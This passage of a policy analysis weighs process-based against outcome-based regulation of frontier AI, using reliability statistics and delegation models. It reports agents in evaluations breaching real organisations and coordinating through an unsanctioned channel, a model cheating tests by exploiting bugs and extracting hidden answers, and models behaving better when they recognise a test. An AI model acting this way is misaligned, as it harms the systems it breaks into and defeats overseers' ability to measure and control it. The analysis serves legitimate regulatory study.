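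The AI proposals also allow for combinations. Coglianese and Crum accept that leashes can coexist with at least some guardrails. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details to a user who asks how to harm themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach should not be the only one.

Schuett and colleagues think some requirements, such as what information developers must report, can already be written as specific rules. They would consider a more rule-heavy system, possibly including banned capabilities or a cap on training compute, if policymakers could write down adequate safety measures, outsiders could develop such measures about as well as the companies, and legal certainty were a major goal. In 2024 they judged that these conditions did not hold. They also mention that US nuclear regulators went in the opposite direction from the paper's proposal, starting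 with concrete rules and only later moving towards principles.

They attach demanding conditions to their case for flexibility. They want regulators to have access to relevant information and the power to correct inadequate practices, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. They also want independent evaluators to test the models and governments to urgently build their own expertise.

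## Rare catastrophes and what a clean record can show

Premise 2 of the argument for regulating process relies partly on the rarity of catastrophes. This rarity matters because, as some simple statistics show, a regulator can learn very little from years without one.

### The rule of three

Suppose that an event has the same probability, p, in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out every value that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest remaining value is the solution to

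(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications in a series of operations. A surgeon with 300 operations and no complications can rule out only complication rates above about 1 percent.

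For AI, one trial could be a model-year, meaning one frontier model in use for one year. Twenty models in use for three years make 60 model-years. If none of the models contributes to a catastrophe, the upper bound on the yearly rate is 3/60, or 5 percent per model. At that rate, 20 models would cause about one catastrophe a year, so three clean years would rule out only very pessimistic views.

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean model-years, or 1,500 years with 20 models. This target is not especially strict, since 20 models at exactly that rate would still cause a catastrophe every 500 years on average.

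Counting conversations as trials doesn't help, even though a popular model can have billions of them. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3 in a billion per conversation, which allows an average of three catastrophes in the next billion. The same reasoning applies whatever unit is counted.

The true rate may be far below the upper bound. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that people should combine a clean record with what they already know. In one example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients. An analyst who expects the new agent to be about as safe, and is 95 percent sure that its rate is below 0.75 percent,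 would get an upper bound of 0.11 percent.

Frontier AI has no predecessor with a known catastrophe rate, so people have to base their starting estimates on arguments they disagree about. One person might think the yearly rate is 1 percent, with as much confidence as one catastrophe in 100 model-years would justify. Under Winkler and colleagues' method, 60 clean model-years would lower this estimate to about 0.6 percent. Someone who started with equally firm evidence for one in a million would barely change their estimate, and the two estimates would still differ by a factor of thousands.

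### Models that keep changing

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that the probability stays the same. Neither assumption fits frontier AI. Developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and a clean record from a model that can't help design a pathogen is poor evidence about a model that can. Most of the 60 model-years might come from models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

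Copies of the same model also share its flaws. If an unusual instruction or event triggers one of these flaws, thousands of copies could fail on the same day after years without trouble. Counting each copy as a separate trial would therefore make a clean record look much more reassuring than it is.

Software engineers had a similar problem long before frontier AI. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that fixing one fault can introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the program can become. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time again. They add that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. AI developers retrain their models, connect them to new tools and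 release them to new users, so they seldom have a long record of one system in one environment.

### The limits of testing software

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Such a strict limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

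If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude that its chance of running for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. To have a 50 percent chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

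Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one unit until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 units at once would take 114 years.

They found an exception. If a system receives one input a month in real use, but engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, they could finish testing in 16 days. Short questions to a chatbot are somewhat like this, but a task that takes an AI agent several days is not. Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that confidence then depends more on whether the test itself is trustworthy.

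Their 1993 paper also bears directly on process-based rules, because it covers how far to trust a product whose development method has always succeeded before. If the method has worked n times out of n, and the observer began with no idea how good it was, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer had applied its safety framework to eight models, all successfully, the chance of success with the ninth would be 9/10, leaving a 10 percent chance of failure. Even this is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the ninth model resembles the first eight and that somebody has verified that all eight were safe enough.

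Aviation regulators set no numerical reliability requirement in their software guidance, because no available method could establish such numbers with enough confidence. They recommended good development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that following these practices fell far short of showing that the software was reliable enough. In 2011 they still found little hard evidence that the practices improved the chances of success.

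The software may still have been safe. Some complex products, including American telephone switches, have proved extremely reliable, but people learned this from operating many copies for years. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that its safety does not depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice meant having separate safety mechanisms.

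### Comparing two sets of rules

A regulator may only need to know whether a new rule has reduced the rate of catastrophes, rather than the exact rate, but even this can be hard to learn from a decade's record. Suppose that catastrophes happen once every 50 years on average, and that a very successful rule halves the rate to once every 100 years. Without the rule, the average number of catastrophes in ten years is 0.2, and the chance of seeing none is e^−0.2, or 82 percent. With the rule, the average is 0.1 and the chance of seeing none is 90 percent, so most observers would see a clean decade in either case.

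Someone who initially gave the rule a 50 percent chance of working should raise that to only 52.5 percent after a clean decade. If at least one catastrophe happened instead, they should lower it to about 34 percent, so even a disaster would not prove the rule had failed. A regulator that knew the old rate exactly would need about 1,000 years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test.

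Comparing upper bounds would be worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing interventions by the rule of three can give incoherent results. For example, a regime with 50 clean years would have an upper bound of 0.06 catastrophes a year and one with ten would have 0.3, so the first would look five times safer just because it was older.

Premise 2 is therefore right that a regulator can't enforce a limit on catastrophes by counting them. If the law allowed each developer one catastrophe per 10,000 years, a developer whose true rate was one per 100 years would still have a 90 percent chance of getting through its first decade without one. By the time the regulator had evidence of a breach, a catastrophe would already have happened.

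But a regulator can't validate a process by counting catastrophes either, a difficulty the National Academies acknowledged. If a state adopts process-based AI rules and then goes ten years without a catastrophe, it will have learned almost nothing about whether the rules work. The rarity of catastrophes is a reason to reject one kind of outcome-based rule, but not evidence that process-based rules do better.

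The rarity of catastrophes does not count against every fixed limit. Regulators based the pressure cap on pipelines on engineers' knowledge of how pressure breaks steel, not on a comparison of explosion rates under different caps. Any rule against rare catastrophes needs some support of this kind, whether it requires a process or sets a limit.

### Paying for the harm afterwards

Liability seems to avoid the measurement problem because a court has to calculate the harm only after it has happened. In principle, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution worth its cost. This incentive fails if the developer can't pay for all the harm.

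Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The average harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own average loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would save society ten times its price, but the developer would lose money by buying it.

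Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The judgment proof problem*, showed that it also weakens the incentive to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 in assets buys full cover against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium goes toward the $70,000 they would not have had to pay without insurance.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. The case for liability is stronger when private parties know more about the risk than the government does, and the case for regulation is stronger when they might be unable to pay for the harm or might escape being sued. The fourth consideration is administrative cost. AI catastrophes make the choice difficult because developers may know more than regulators but be unable to pay.

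One response is to require developers to carry insurance. An insurer with money at stake could do some of the regulator's work by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to reduce risk if insurers can observe how much care a company takes. If they can't, it tends to weaken those incentives, because careful and careless companies pay the same premium and neither has to pay for the harm. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets can also keep out small firms whose activities would have been worthwhile.

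Insurers would thus need to judge a developer's precautions, the same task that process-based rules give regulators. They would also have little loss history on which to base a price. For a policy that pays $1 billion after a catastrophe, covering the average loss would take a premium of $50 million a year at a 5 percent risk, but only $100,000 at a risk of 1 in 10,000. Sixty model-years without a catastrophe are compatible with either risk. Insurance could still help with smaller and more frequent harms, and an insurer might insist on inspections that a regulator couldn't afford. But insurers' money is limited too, so some of the largest losses would remain uncovered.

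### Near misses as a substitute

If catastrophes are too rare to count, regulators could count near misses, events that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Suppose there were 40 near misses one year and 20 the next, after a new rule took effect. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop, so a regulator could learn more from these two years than from counting catastrophes for centuries.

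The US offshore drilling regulator has a near-miss reporting system run by the Department of Transportation's statistics bureau. The National Academies thought that such data might reveal measurable events linked closely enough to catastrophes that the regulator could set limits on them. But their *Summary Assessment* warns that the correlation between such events and catastrophes may be too weak for enforceable outcome-based rules, although the data could still help regulators monitor the effects of their rules and help companies assess their own programmes.

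The correlation matters because the rate of catastrophes equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. A rule might reduce near misses without preventing the ones most likely to become catastrophes. According to the National Academies, reducing ordinary workplace injuries in the offshore industry may have little discernible effect on the causes of explosions and capsizings. Low injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery also gave a misleading impression of safety before its 2005 explosion. Regulators may also choose an indicator because it is easy to measure, rather than because it tracks the risk of catastrophe.

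### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that can take actions, such as running programs, in pursuit of a goal) repeatedly gained access to real computer systems without authorisation. The largest known case began on July 11, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that those 700 mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

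Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, September 2026) reported a fourth Anthropic incident.

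These five incidents show that containment failures are no longer hypothetical, and they are much stronger evidence than a clean record would have been. If a developer's agents broke out of its tests only once a century, the chance of a breakout in any given year would be about 1 percent. A single incident therefore makes a once-a-century rate hard to believe, whereas a clean year would barely have supported it.

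However, a regulator can't calculate a rate from these incidents alone. It would need to know how many evaluations the companies ran and how many of those gave agents a path to the internet. It would also have to decide what counts as one incident, since the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were coordinating with each other and are closer to one event than to 700.

The attack on Hugging Face also shows how easily a developer can miss such an event. The attack ended on July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were the likely attackers until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). For several days, the victim knew more about the attack than the developer did. This is some evidence against premise 3, which assumes the firm is best placed to know what its technology is doing.

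The five incidents are also not a representative sample of the events that could lead to a catastrophe. They happened during evaluations, some of which were badly configured, and several of the agents' tasks already involved hacking. Break-ins are relevant to cyberattacks and loss of control, but they are weak evidence of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The known cases are only those that somebody detected and disclosed, and an agent that could cause a catastrophe might be unusually good at avoiding detection.

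Even if the five break-ins had been independent and otherwise similar, they would be too few to show how often a break-in becomes a catastrophe. None of them did, but the exact version of the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 45 percent on that rate.

A regulator could still use such incidents to find out which safeguards failed and to require repairs. Penalising developers according to how many they report would be riskier, because a developer that monitored its agents poorly would detect fewer break-ins and appear safer than a more careful one.

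## Hazards that nobody understands well enough to measure

People who say that regulators don't understand the hazards of frontier AI may mean that developers know something relevant that regulators don't (an information asymmetry), or that neither knows (shared ignorance). An information asymmetry gives regulators a reason to rely on developers or to make them disclose what they know, but shared ignorance does not, because developers don't have the answer either.

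The usual argument for process-based rules relies on both poor understanding of the hazards (premise 1) and the firm's greater knowledge (premise 3). These premises are compatible, but the regulator gains less by deferring to a firm that shares more of its ignorance. In formal models of delegation, the regulator gains nothing by deferring if the firm is no better informed.

Information asymmetry is easily confused with shared ignorance. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, began with the familiar point that regulated firms know far more than their overseers. She then used "information asymmetry" to describe a further problem, which is that even people inside the firms are still learning what their technologies can do. That is mostly shared ignorance, and making the firms more open would not solve it.

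The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, treats gaps in scientific understanding and information asymmetries as separate challenges. It points out that even if scientists closed the gaps, policymakers would still lack information held by developers.

### What developers know, could find out and can't

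Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at finding security flaws. The developer knows how it trained the model, how the model did on internal tests, and what went wrong along the way. Outsiders can't easily work this out, since training a comparable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A duty to disclose could give them this information.

However, regulators don't always learn what developers know. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia to the EU's AI Office. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the reporting duty depends on an unclear definition of "serious incident".

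The developer could learn other facts by paying for research. For example, it may not know how much the model helps novice hackers. Researchers could recruit novices, give the model to only some of them, and compare the results, as one randomised trial did for laboratory biology. A regulator could require such a study. Otherwise, the developer might prefer not to know, for the reason Coglianese and Lazer gave: a bad result could oblige it to adopt expensive safeguards.

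Nobody knows how a new model will behave in the many situations that no test has covered, or how attackers and defenders will adapt to it. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers can't always predict what behaviours will emerge in training, and can't give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful one. They cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

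### One model, three measurements

A developer that wants to act at a threshold needs something to measure. One of the best-known measures of AI capability is METR's 50% time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A longer horizon suggests that the model can do more on its own, including more dangerous things.

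In June 2026, METR (2026) published its attempt to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same testing software. The horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

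| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks after it discarded the attempts.

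METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model can do within the rules, while counting it as success measures what it can do by any means. The second measure may matter more for a risk such as cyberattacks, since a model that steals the answers to a test has shown some skill at breaking into things. If a safety framework had set its threshold at 50 hours, the choice of scoring method would have determined whether the model crossed it.

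METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. That may well be right, but METR based it on an extrapolation of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the published account. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

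More disclosure might not have helped much. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. The three estimates diverged because of how the model behaved in the tests, and OpenAI could not have settled which was right by handing over more documents.

Time horizons may also overstate what models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they greatly exaggerate models' abilities in real research, which is messier than a task that a computer can mark, and he cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and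 colleagues report in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Models that can recognise a test

METR could at least see much of the cheating. Testers have a harder problem if a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

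In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would correctly identify the test about 76 percent of the time and the best model 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. This shows that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not how often they consider whether they are being tested without being asked, or change their behaviour when they think they are.

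Some evidence suggests that AI models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. The researchers observed more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation. Test results could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

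A clean series of tests is much weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests and behave well in them. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks, but recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. It would misbehave in only 0.1 percent of tests. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 clean tests to rule out such a model, instead of 300, and no number would be enough if it recognised every test.

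GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly overt, and OpenAI detected and reported incidents from its internal use. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults in tests, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to hide them. METR thinks that testing before release can't determine whether a model is hiding faults, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

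Evaluation awareness affects the developer's own tests as much as anyone else's, so before release the developer is largely as ignorant as outsiders are. After release, the developer regains an advantage because it can monitor how people use the model and what the model does. Premise 3 is therefore a better reason to make developers monitor their models than to trust their predictions.

### Risk models with nothing to check them against

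Engineers in other industries have estimated the risk of disasters that had never happened. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which US nuclear regulators published in 1975, broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This method works if engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to ask what stands in the way of doing the same for AI. They begin by noting that the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, and that specialists have not agreed on what it is.

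A risk model can cover only a few of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, so its total is probably too low. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A developer can use a lower bound to decide which safeguard to improve first, but not to determine that the overall risk is acceptable, which the Code requires before the developer proceeds.

Most current risk models also treat their parameters as independent. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps, and an AI model has a 50 percent chance of being able to do each one. If the chances are independent, the chance that it can do all five is about 3 percent. But an AI model that can write malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. If being able to do one step meant being able to do all of them, that chance would be 50 percent.

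The data for the individual steps are poor as well. Benchmarks can show that a capability exists, but not how often people will use it to cause harm. Incident records are incomplete and often don't show what part AI played. Few experts know both AI and a field such as cyberattacks well enough to fill the gaps. Some researchers have used AI models in place of experts, which is somewhat circular when assessing the risks of AI models.

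The hardest problem is checking whether a risk model's estimates are right. Flood models can be tested against flood records, but there is no record of AI catastrophes, which the risk models are meant to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the parts that researchers can test, for example by comparing an estimate of how much an AI model helps novice hackers with a study of real novices. Workshop participants also did not settle who should build the risk models and who should check them, although they warned against letting an organisation audit a developer that it also advises.

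A regulator reviewing a developer's risk assessment has no accepted standard to judge it by. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

### Does risk management assume too much?

Bronwyn Howell, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, concludes that risk management is the wrong tool for generative AI. She relies on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't.

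AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) argues that to manage a harm, a firm must be able to define it, detect it, and design something that prevents it or limits its effects. But developers of large language models don't know how or why their models produce particular outputs, and other people use the models in ways the developers never planned. Developers therefore can't identify all the possible harms in advance. At best, a required process will deal with harms that somebody has already encountered or can anticipate.

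Howell (2024) argues in her full report, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, that risk management regimes "presume knowledge of outcomes that is just not available". She accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for specific uses and ways of compensating victims. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes her proposal for an insurance fund, possibly international.

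Howell's argument works well against anyone who treats a completed risk assessment as proof of safety. It is less convincing against precautions for the catastrophes named in AI laws, because people have already imagined those catastrophes but don't know how likely they are. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* explains that people can know an action might have certain bad outcomes and have little idea how likely each one is. A developer can guard against theft of its model without knowing how likely theft is, although it would need some idea of the probability to decide how much to spend.

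The same uncertainty would make Howell's alternative, an insurance fund, as hard to price as private cover, and compensation can't undo mass deaths. She allows for stopping a release where there is an unknown probability of genuine catastrophe and "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent, but she doesn't specify how a regulator would recognise that point. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers may adopt ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait.

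### When a required process produces knowledge

Defenders of process-based rules can reply that poor understanding of the risks is the reason to require a process. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. On this view, the law makes developers investigate the risks, and the public and policymakers learn from the findings.

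The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation partly supports this reply. It did not produce a reliable horizon, but it usefully showed how often the model cheated. Jackson and colleagues similarly think a risk model is worth building even before anyone puts numbers in it, because the work exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence.

A process produces knowledge only if it includes an investigation that could turn out badly for the developer. Writing down what the developer already believes adds no knowledge, and neither does a test that the model would pass whether or not it was dangerous. The rule also has to make the developer investigate when it would rather not know the result.

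Developers then have to share the results. If each developer keeps its failures to itself, the others may repeat them, and the regulator can't tell whether a problem is common. The workshop participants complained that developers tend to highlight good results, and that evaluations are hard to compare between companies because there is no standard format. They suggested legal protection for developers that disclose a danger before finding a remedy. The summaries that California requires may also be hard to compare, because each developer chooses its own tests.

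A developer can study novice hackers before it releases a model, but it can learn how the model behaves among millions of users only by releasing it. The public then bears part of the risk of the experiment. A gradual release would limit that risk for harms that start small and give some warning, but it would do much less against a catastrophe that a single user could cause.

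## Delegating to a better-informed firm with different interests

When a developer knows something that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can use that knowledge by letting the developer decide, but the developer will decide partly in its own interest. Economists call this arrangement delegation, and since the 1970s they have studied how much freedom the better-informed side should get. Most of them had bosses and employees in mind, but their models can also be used to work out how much difference in interests (premise 4) a regulator can tolerate for a given size of the developer's advantage in knowledge (premise 3).

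### Knowledge comes with bias

The standard model comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. A principal, such as a regulator, has authority over a decision but doesn't know a fact that the right choice depends on. An agent, such as a firm, knows the fact but wants a somewhat different outcome. The principal can't pay the agent for choosing well. It can only specify which decisions are allowed, and the agent then picks its favourite. Allowing more decisions lets the agent use more of its knowledge, but also gives it more room to serve its own interests.

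Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, considered regulation a common setting for this problem. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, later solved a more general version and applied it to a monopolist with private information. They found that if the two sides' preferences are similar enough, the principal does best to allow any decision within an interval. For a firm that always wants to go too far, this generally means letting it choose freely below a cap.

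Under a related rule of thumb in political science, the ally principle, a principal should delegate more to agents who share its preferences. It implies that Congress should give the executive branch less discretion when the other party holds the presidency, a prediction Epstein and O'Halloran set out to test in *Delegating Powers*. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, reported that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion, so even lawmakers who don't mind risk can gain from an expert's knowledge.

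*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) defines the uncertainty principle as the claim that delegation becomes more valuable as the unknown fact becomes more variable. The usual case for process-based AI rules similarly treats poor understanding of the hazards as a reason to leave more to the developer. The principle would support that case only if the developer understood the hazards, because it assumes that the agent knows the fact.

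### A worked example

Suppose a regulator must decide how widely a firm may deploy a new model, on a scale from 0 (the model stays in the laboratory) to 1 (anyone can use it without restrictions). The best level for the public is t, which is low if the model is dangerous. The regulator doesn't know t and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The firm knows t but would like to deploy at t + b, where b is its bias. If the model is deployed at level d, the regulator's loss is (d − t)², so large errors are much worse than small ones.

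If the regulator fixes the level itself, its best choice is 1/2, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the firm full discretion, the firm always overshoots by b, and the regulator loses b².

A third option is to let the firm choose any level up to a cap. The best cap is 1 − b. The firm gets the level it wants if t is below 1 − 2b, which costs the regulator b². Otherwise the firm stops at the cap, and the error ranges evenly from b too high to b too low, for an average loss of b²/3. The total is

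(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3

Finally, the regulator could ask the firm what t is and then make the decision. The firm would exaggerate, and the regulator would expect it to. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that in this situation the firm can credibly reveal only which of a few ranges t falls into, and that its reports are more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. At b = 0.2 there are only two ranges, below and above 0.1, and at b = 0.4 the regulator learns nothing.

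| Regulator's average loss | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ask the firm, then decide | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Discretion under a cap at 1 − b | 0.029 | 0.075 |

At b = 0.2, the regulator gains more from the firm's knowledge than it loses from the firm's bias, so even full discretion is better than a fixed level. Full discretion is also better than asking the firm for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) has a consistent result, that a principal should hand over control instead of asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. At b = 0.4, the conflict is too large for full discretion, which is almost twice as bad as the fixed level.

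Full discretion and a fixed level perform equally well at a bias of b = 0.29. Discretion under a cap is better than a fixed level for any bias below 0.5, although the advantage is small by b = 0.4. The advantage disappears at 0.5 and above, because the firm then wants a level of at least 1/2 whatever it knows.

The regulator's own expertise can take the place of the firm's. If the regulator's staff could narrow t to a range half as wide, the regulator would lose only 0.021 by setting a fixed level in the middle of that range. This is about half the loss from full discretion at b = 0.2, and close to the 0.019 that the regulator would lose with a new cap suited to the narrower range.

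The table row on asking the firm applies only to claims that nobody can check. The American state laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't invent a test result without legal risk. It has more room to exaggerate on matters of judgement, such as how well the test reflects real use.

### If the firm doesn't know either

Under shared ignorance, the firm also considers every value of t equally likely. With full discretion, it chooses 1/2 + b, its best guess, and the regulator loses 1/12 + b². This is worse than the fixed level at any bias above zero, because the firm's choice reflects its bias but no extra knowledge.

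Real firms are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the firm knows t with probability q and otherwise knows no more than the regulator. Full discretion then beats the fixed level only if q exceeds 12b². The firm must know t more than 12 percent of the time if its bias is 0.1, and more than 48 percent if its bias is 0.2. If its bias is above 0.29, the fixed level is better even when the firm always knows t.

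A lower cap protects the regulator from an ignorant firm. If the cap is 1/2, the regulator's best guess, the firm can deploy less widely than that but not more. An ignorant firm will choose 1/2, so the regulator does no worse than with a fixed level. A firm that knows the model is dangerous can still deploy it less widely, and sometimes will if its bias is below 0.5.

But a low cap gives the firm less reason to learn t. The last column of this table shows how much learning t would reduce the firm's own loss, (d − t − b)², at a bias of 0.2.

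| b = 0.2 | Regulator's loss if firm knows t | Regulator's loss if firm doesn't | Value to the firm of learning t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Cap at 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| Cap at 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.123 | 0.062 |
| Full discretion | 0.040 | 0.123 | 0.083 |

Lowering the cap from 0.8 to 0.5 removes about 85 percent of the firm's incentive to investigate. This is a serious argument for giving the firm discretion when it could discover facts that are still unknown.

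*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) examines what a principal should do when the agent must spend resources to learn the fact. If the agent's bias is small, the best set of permitted decisions has a cap and also a gap around the decision that an uninformed agent would prefer. The gap gives the agent a reason to learn the fact. An AI law on this pattern might allow a small trial or a wide release, but prohibit the moderate release that an uninformed developer would choose. Such a law would be hard to defend when moderate release turned out to be right, and Ball and Gao acknowledge that the best set can lead to decisions that both sides would want to change afterwards. Requiring the developer to do a study is more direct, if the regulator can tell whether the developer did it properly.

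Their model also produces an exception to the ally principle. Under some conditions, the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because the principal then loses less by using the gap. In *Delegating to Enemies*, Gersen and Vermeule (2012) call the principle an axiom of institutional design but argue that it often fails in practice.

A principal can be better off with a less expert agent. Anesi and Seidmann prove that for every intermediate bias, some agent who can't tell certain situations apart will serve the principal better than a full expert with the same bias. For example, suppose a firm with a bias of 0.2 knows only whether t is in the lower or upper half of the range, and the regulator allows only two levels, 0.25 and 0.75. The firm will choose the level that matches what it knows, and the regulator will lose 0.021. With a fully informed firm, the regulator would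 lose 0.029 even under the best cap. The full expert is harder to control because it would choose the higher level when it knew t was just below the midpoint.

A coarse pass-or-fail test could therefore be quite valuable to a regulator if its results are reliable. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that reliable results can be difficult to get.

### When too much is far worse than too little

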